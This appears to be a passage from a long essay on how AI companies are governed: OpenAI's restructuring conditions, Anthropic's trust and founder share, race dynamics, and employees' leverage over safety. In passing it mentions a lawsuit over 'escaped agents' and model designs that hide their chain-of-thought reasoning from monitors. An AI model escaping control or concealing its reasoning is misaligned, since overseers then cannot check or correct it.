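The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the Foundation can order more safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own rules would allow the release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

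These conditions are stronger than the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation, mainly because public officials back them. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so in practice largely the same people were supervising themselves. The Foundation also gains when the company grows quickly, because its stake is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

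The conditions could also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. The officials have acted, but California's lawsuit over the escaped agents rests mainly on laws that also apply to companies without a mission.

Musk tried to enforce the original mission in court. He had given OpenAI about $38 million and argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He sued in February 2024, withdrew the case and sued again in federal court that August. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors. Musk also owned a competitor. Private lawsuits are a weak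 way to enforce a mission partly because the people with enough money and motivation to sue may have interests besides protecting it.

### Anthropic's trust and founder share

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter. They chose a different structure for Anthropic, in which an ordinary board answers to shareholders and a separate body elects most of the board's members.

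That body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, dates from 2023. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a purpose trust, which is run to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a single Class T share, which has no economic value but lets them elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

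Since the shares began trading on 19 November 2026, a second special share has mattered as much. Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, holds one Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute those votes. The public's Class A shares have the other 49.9 percent. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters.

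Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and if no majority agrees, the founders' share follows the split in the public's votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Any four of the seven can therefore decide an ordinary vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could decide it.

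The founder share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. According to International Business Times, a 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. thezvi expects this to happen well after the date when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. Public shareholders would then elect the directors the trust doesn't choose, but only about a third of the board would come up for election each year, which would slow any takeover attempt. The trust's share has no expiry date.

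Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to elect directors willing to do so. A spokesperson stressed this limit in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* two weeks after Altman's dismissal, when clients wanted to hear that Anthropic was stable. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought something like the OpenAI crisis could still happen there.

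### What could override the trust

In the original design of Anthropic's trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune reported that a paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI rated Anthropic's structure as better but singled out this "kill switch". If investors controlled the switch, they could use it in the kind of dispute that the trust exists to settle.

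Outsiders couldn't easily judge how serious this was. On 7 October 2026, before the prospectus became public, loops (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, wrote in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's charter didn't allow shareholders to override the trust. Any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

loops also found that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. The other six directors could therefore split three to three, and the chief executive could break the tie. Until the trustees filled the seat, they had a majority only on paper.

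Under Anthropic's new structure, according to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and employees' special votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This is a major improvement for anyone who feared that Amazon, Google or a hedge fund might buy enough stock to abolish the trust. But it makes the trust weakest against management and staff acting together, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's could use their votes.

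### Protection or concentration

The structure does protect a management that wants to be careful. If investors had been angry about the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run, they could have sold their shares but not replaced the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic warned buyers its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. An investor who buys after reading that warning has little basis for complaining about a pause.

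The founders have also reduced their financial incentive to hurry. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $25 billion at the end of November, and has pledged to give away 80 percent. The founder in the earlier example, who had a $20 billion stake, would accept an extra extinction risk of about 1 in 61. If he had pledged 80 percent of the stake and cared only about what he kept, he would accept about 1 in 260. That is less than a quarter of the risk he would accept without the pledge, but still about 150 times what the world should accept. The pledge would reduce the risk he accepts by less if he also cared about how much his charities received.

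Critics answer that the founder share protects whatever the founders want. Mark Zuckerberg has had majority control of Meta's votes for years. According to The Straits Times, Meta resisted activist shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. In that case, founder control blocked shareholders who were asking for more care. Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but if they misjudge how dangerous a model is, nobody outside the company can outvote them.

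The trust is supposed to correct such mistakes. According to Lichtenberg, its trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. They are able people with no stake in the profits, but none specializes in controlling AI systems. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee that nominates directors.

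The evidence partly supports both views. Anthropic's structure does more than OpenAI's did in 2023 to remove pressure from shareholders who want faster growth. It doesn't stop customers from switching to better models or rivals from training them, and Anthropic must still pay for its computing contracts whether or not it uses them. Most of the pressure in the race models came from rivals, and Gan's labs raced without any shareholder telling them to.

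### "Someone less careful will get there first"

A sincere founder may also speed up a race because of the mission, reasoning that somebody will build powerful AI anyway and that it is better if a careful developer does it first.

This can be correct. Suppose one company is developing a powerful system, and its chance of causing a catastrophe is r. A more careful company joins, and has a probability w of winning. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe is c. If the original company wins, the chance is r′, which may be higher than r because it now has to hurry. The newcomer makes the world safer if

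wc + (1 − w)r′ < r

If r is 20 percent, the result depends on the other three quantities:

| Situation | w | c | r′ | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | – | – | – | 20% |
| Rival doesn't hurry | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Rival hurries | 40% | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| Rival hurries less, but newcomer hurries too | 40% | 15% | 25% | 21% |
| Newcomer is no more careful | 40% | 20% | 25% | 23% |
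| Newcomer rarely wins | 10% | 10% | 25% | 23.5% |

The newcomer must have a good chance of winning, actually be more careful than its rival, and not cause its rival to speed up much. A long lead makes the careful company more likely to win and lets it spend part of that lead on safety.

The reasoning becomes dangerous when several companies use it. Suppose five equally careful companies each believe their own system would be half as dangerous as a rival's. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent with one company, and each additional company raises it by 3 percentage points because they all hurry more. The second company expects a risk of 23 percent if its rival wins and 11.5 percent if it wins itself. With an even chance of each, it expects 17.25 percent, which is lower than 20, so it joins. The third, fourth and fifth also expect to reduce the risk by joining, even after correctly counting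 the extra 3 points. With all five racing, the risk is 32 percent, and the companies' only error was believing they were unusually careful.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and they started OpenAI that year. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Musk fell out with OpenAI, and in March 2023 he set up xAI and signed an open letter asking every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Each departure left the older company in place and added a competitor.

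It is hard to measure whether the newcomers were more careful. If the Future of Life Institute's grades are a fair guide, Anthropic's founders would have a stronger case for beating Meta or xAI than for beating OpenAI, which got the same grade as Anthropic.

How much companies with safety missions affect their rivals' speed is also disputed. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI, whose founders had started it because they feared Google would be careless, set one off anyway when it released ChatGPT that November. Google's managers treated ChatGPT as an emergency and hurried out a chatbot of their own. These events support the claim that one company's restraint may change little, but they also show how much one company can speed up the others.

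A careful newcomer speeds up the race less if it hires researchers and buys chips that its rivals would otherwise have used. When chips are scarce, some of Anthropic's computing power would probably otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Meta. But Anthropic's success also attracts new money to the industry, and its rivals copy its products. A founder who relies on this argument should be able to say which effect is larger, and the answer may change as the company grows from a small laboratory into one of the leaders.

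To avoid a race, OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. One example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Keeping this promise would turn a race between careful companies into a joint project, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is. Anthropic, whose chief executive wrote most of the charter, is now OpenAI's main competitor.

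## Researchers as a check on their employers

OpenAI's board had full legal control of the company in November 2023, but it gave in when most of the staff threatened to leave unless it reinstated the chief executive. Staff could use the same threat to make a chief executive delay a model or keep a promise, without help from a court, an insurer or a customer.

Researchers have this power because they are scarce. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who signed an open letter in July 2026 were 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees. That implies about 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total, and far fewer people who could lead the training of a model. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that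 staff who come to see them as "the bad guys" will be harder to hire and keep.

Suppose an AI company employs 1,000 researchers at $3 million a year each, and they would want 10 percent more to work somewhere they thought reckless. The extra pay would be $300 million a year, less than 0.4 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. Mass resignations would cost far more, since in Gan's model even a month's delay in a close race would cost a company worth $1.3 trillion about $36 billion. A company can therefore afford to pay researchers extra to work there despite their disapproval, but it can't afford to lose a whole team at once.

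Researchers can leave, object while they stay, or choose a careful employer in the first place. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that departures can weaken objections from inside, because the people who care most about a fault are often the first to leave.

### Pay and principle

Some workers accept less money to work for a company they approve of. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2025), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, linked Swedish pay records to measures of how sustainable each employer was, and followed people who changed jobs. Workers earned less at the more sustainable firms, especially if they had high cognitive skills. Clark (2023) puts the gap at 9 to 15 percent and reports that it has widened since 2001. Better work-life balance and career prospects did not seem to explain the gap.

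Such a preference only sometimes affects pay. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* gives the example of men who want coffee in the break room and women who want tea. If both cost the employer the same, even a strong preference doesn't affect wages. Similarly, researchers who care about safety can't reward a careful lab if they think all labs are alike, and it is harder to judge how careful a lab is than to tell an oil company from a wind farm.

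AI companies have tried to hire their rivals' staff with very large offers. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers soon after, including Shengjia Zhao, who became its chief scientist. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match individual offers and that some of his staff had refused even to talk to Mark Zuckerberg. Both chief executives had an interest in making their staff sound loyal.

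The venture capital firm SignalFire gave less partisan figures in its 2025 *State of Talent Report*. It found that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the opposite direction.

These moves may show that a reputation for being careful attracts talent, which would help a careful company stay at the frontier. But Anthropic's valuation also rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in its last private round, so someone who cared only about money would have had good reason to join too.

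### Google and Project Maven

The best-known staff protest in the industry was at Google in 2018, over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and its uses were not offensive. In June it told staff it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

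The protest changed Google's policy for almost seven years. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had kept working with other suppliers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, Project Maven later used a model made by Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its AI in autonomous "kill chains". The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and eventually agreed to one with OpenAI that, by the newsletter's account, allows this use. When a company or its staff refuse work, a rival can take it on.

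### Resignations and exit agreements at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, both left in May 2024. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Their departures did not save their team or get it the computing power OpenAI had promised. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

The resignations drew attention to OpenAI's exit agreements, a problem the company could fix more easily. The agreements barred departing staff from criticising OpenAI, and anyone who broke the terms could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign, although he said the shares were about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the press reported the terms, Altman said he was "embarrassed" by them and promised to change the agreements,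 and OpenAI released former staff from the restrictions.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the "Right to Warn" letter. They argued that companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). They asked for an end to retaliation and to agreements that forbid criticism, and for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators and independent organisations. The signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, according to TechRepublic. Juliette Powell, who studies employee protests, told TechRepublic that such letters "don't amount to much" without public support.

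The letter, or at least its requests, had some effect. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the exit agreements became a scandal. That September, California passed a law giving whistleblowers some protection. But neither change required companies to slow down or spend more on safety.

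### Greg Brockman's second donation

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes tight rules on AI and can legally spend unlimited sums on American elections. At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs, to explain the company's links with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it.

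Ten days later, Brockman told staff that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the couple. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the employees with his reversal. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC to which OpenAI staff pledged more than $200,000, credits both the employees and outside pressure.

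The dates leave some doubt, because Leading the Future had said the money would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, and Brockman had already missed that date before the meeting in May. Staff may have complained earlier, or he may have had his own reasons. OpenAI says the donation was personal. The head of a nonprofit tied to the super PAC told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny this.

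The group did not need the money to keep operating. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders gave a combined $50 million. In October the group was spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

### The summer and autumn of 2026

Amodei and several of his co-founders signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for a slowdown, as did Zhao at Meta and Pachocki at OpenAI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic endorsed it. An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive has signed, and the letter demanded nothing from the employers themselves. It was more useful for showing staff at each company how many people at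 rival companies shared their worry, which a firm needs to know when deciding whether to slow down.

Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he believed in Anthropic's safety work, and he trained new models there. On 8 September he resigned, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Financial Express (2026). He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He left before his equity had vested, according to NDTV.

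*Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that X users viewed his posts more than 100 million times. Sceptics often dismiss AI companies' warnings as marketing, but that is harder to believe of someone who gave up his shares and his career. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He also said that present models posed little risk and that the company was "trying its best", but conceded that it had no plan for making superintelligence safe.

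That week, AI workers urged their executives to pause, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rivals, and four days after Coxon's resignation Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but there were other pressures. Altman had talked about pacing in July, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the companies before Coxon left. His resignation probably affected when and how strongly the executives spoke more than what they believed.

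A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, is trying to turn this mood into lasting pressure by helping workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon's post and urged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. The group is too new to have much of a record.

### Three dismissals

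On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Over the summer Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to build designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive and, with OpenAI's permission, sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

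On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry and asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press.

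OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that the breach went beyond what they had described, but did not say how.

All three deny sharing confidential information. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports the reason each says OpenAI gave. Korbak says it objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI's reason was that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. Wang says she had opened an executive's email by mistake, using access OpenAI had given her for recruiting, and reported it within minutes.

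Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of research and safety signed the July letter, so the company evidently lets staff voice a good deal of worry openly. But the three accused researchers say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would deny it too.

The dismissals can weaken staff pressure whatever the reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable and set clear rules for working with safety organisations. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with their recommendations. Clear rules would help most, because commercial rivalry makes nearly every technical detail secret, and researchers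 can hardly warn outsiders about a dangerous design without describing it.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or has violated SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

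The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, who trained models. It also excludes contractors. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to a journalist, the public or METR. Balesni's talk with a board member might qualify, but Korbak's messages to METR would not.

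Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees who report illegal conduct, but most of what worries AI researchers is legal. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer misled investors. But Anthropic has told investors that AI poses existential risks, so an employee who fears such a catastrophe could hardly claim that the company hid the danger.

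The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It would protect current and former staff and contractors nationwide who report AI dangers to regulators, to Congress or inside the company, and no employment contract could waive those rights. Like SB 53, it would not protect people who took a warning straight to the press.

Employees may get more protection by acting together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* explains that the National Labor Relations Act bars companies from firing workers for organising over their working conditions, even if only two workers are involved. Safety staffing and whistleblower rules could count as working conditions. A general threat to humanity probably would not, because it harms everyone else's conditions as much as the workers'.

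The essay also suggests how staff could ease a race. Suppose OpenAI's managers say they must build a design that hides its reasoning before Anthropic does. If employees at both companies agreed to refuse, each company would have less reason to fear the other. Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead, and the essay concedes that such a deal might be borderline legal. But its main point is that scarce researchers depend less on the law than other workers do, since a company can't easily replace dozens of them.

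### Limits on staff power

Employees' shares give them a financial reason to accept cuts to safety work. The founder in the earlier example gained $2 billion when such cuts raised his company's value by a tenth. A researcher with $10 million of shares would gain $1 million, which may matter more to him than $2 billion does to a billionaire. Anthropic's staff have pledged many of their shares to charity, so this incentive may be weaker there. Employees who resign also lose any shares that haven't vested, which makes leaving expensive.

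Resignations also change who is left. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers are worried about safety. Each year a quarter of the worried ones leave, along with 5 percent of the rest. The company replaces everyone who leaves, and 15 percent of the new hires are worried.

| Years | Worried researchers, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 242 |
| 2 | 196 |
| 3 | 160 |

After three years, the share of researchers who are worried has fallen by almost half, although nobody has changed their mind. Worry can also spread among those who stay, as it evidently did in 2026, but that took a dramatic break-in. Worried researchers leave steadily without any such event.

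When a researcher leaves a company, a rival may gain what the company loses. Leike's move probably strengthened safety research at Anthropic, and for a safety researcher that may be the best outcome. But when a researcher who makes models more capable moves from one frontier company to another, the industry advances just as fast. Only people who leave the field altogether, as Coxon did, slow it down, and they give up their influence inside it.

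AI systems could eventually do the work that makes researchers hard to replace. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to estimate the second. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

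AI that makes researchers more productive doesn't weaken their leverage straight away. If it triples what each researcher can do, a company that loses a tenth of its researchers still loses about a tenth of its output, and its rivals have the same tools. The people who do what AI can't may even become more valuable for a while. Their leverage disappears when AI can replace them completely. According to Astral Codex Ten, recursive self-improvement could start making them obsolete as soon as 2027, and they should organise before then. Fewer researchers would also mean fewer people who know enough about a dangerous model to warn anyone.
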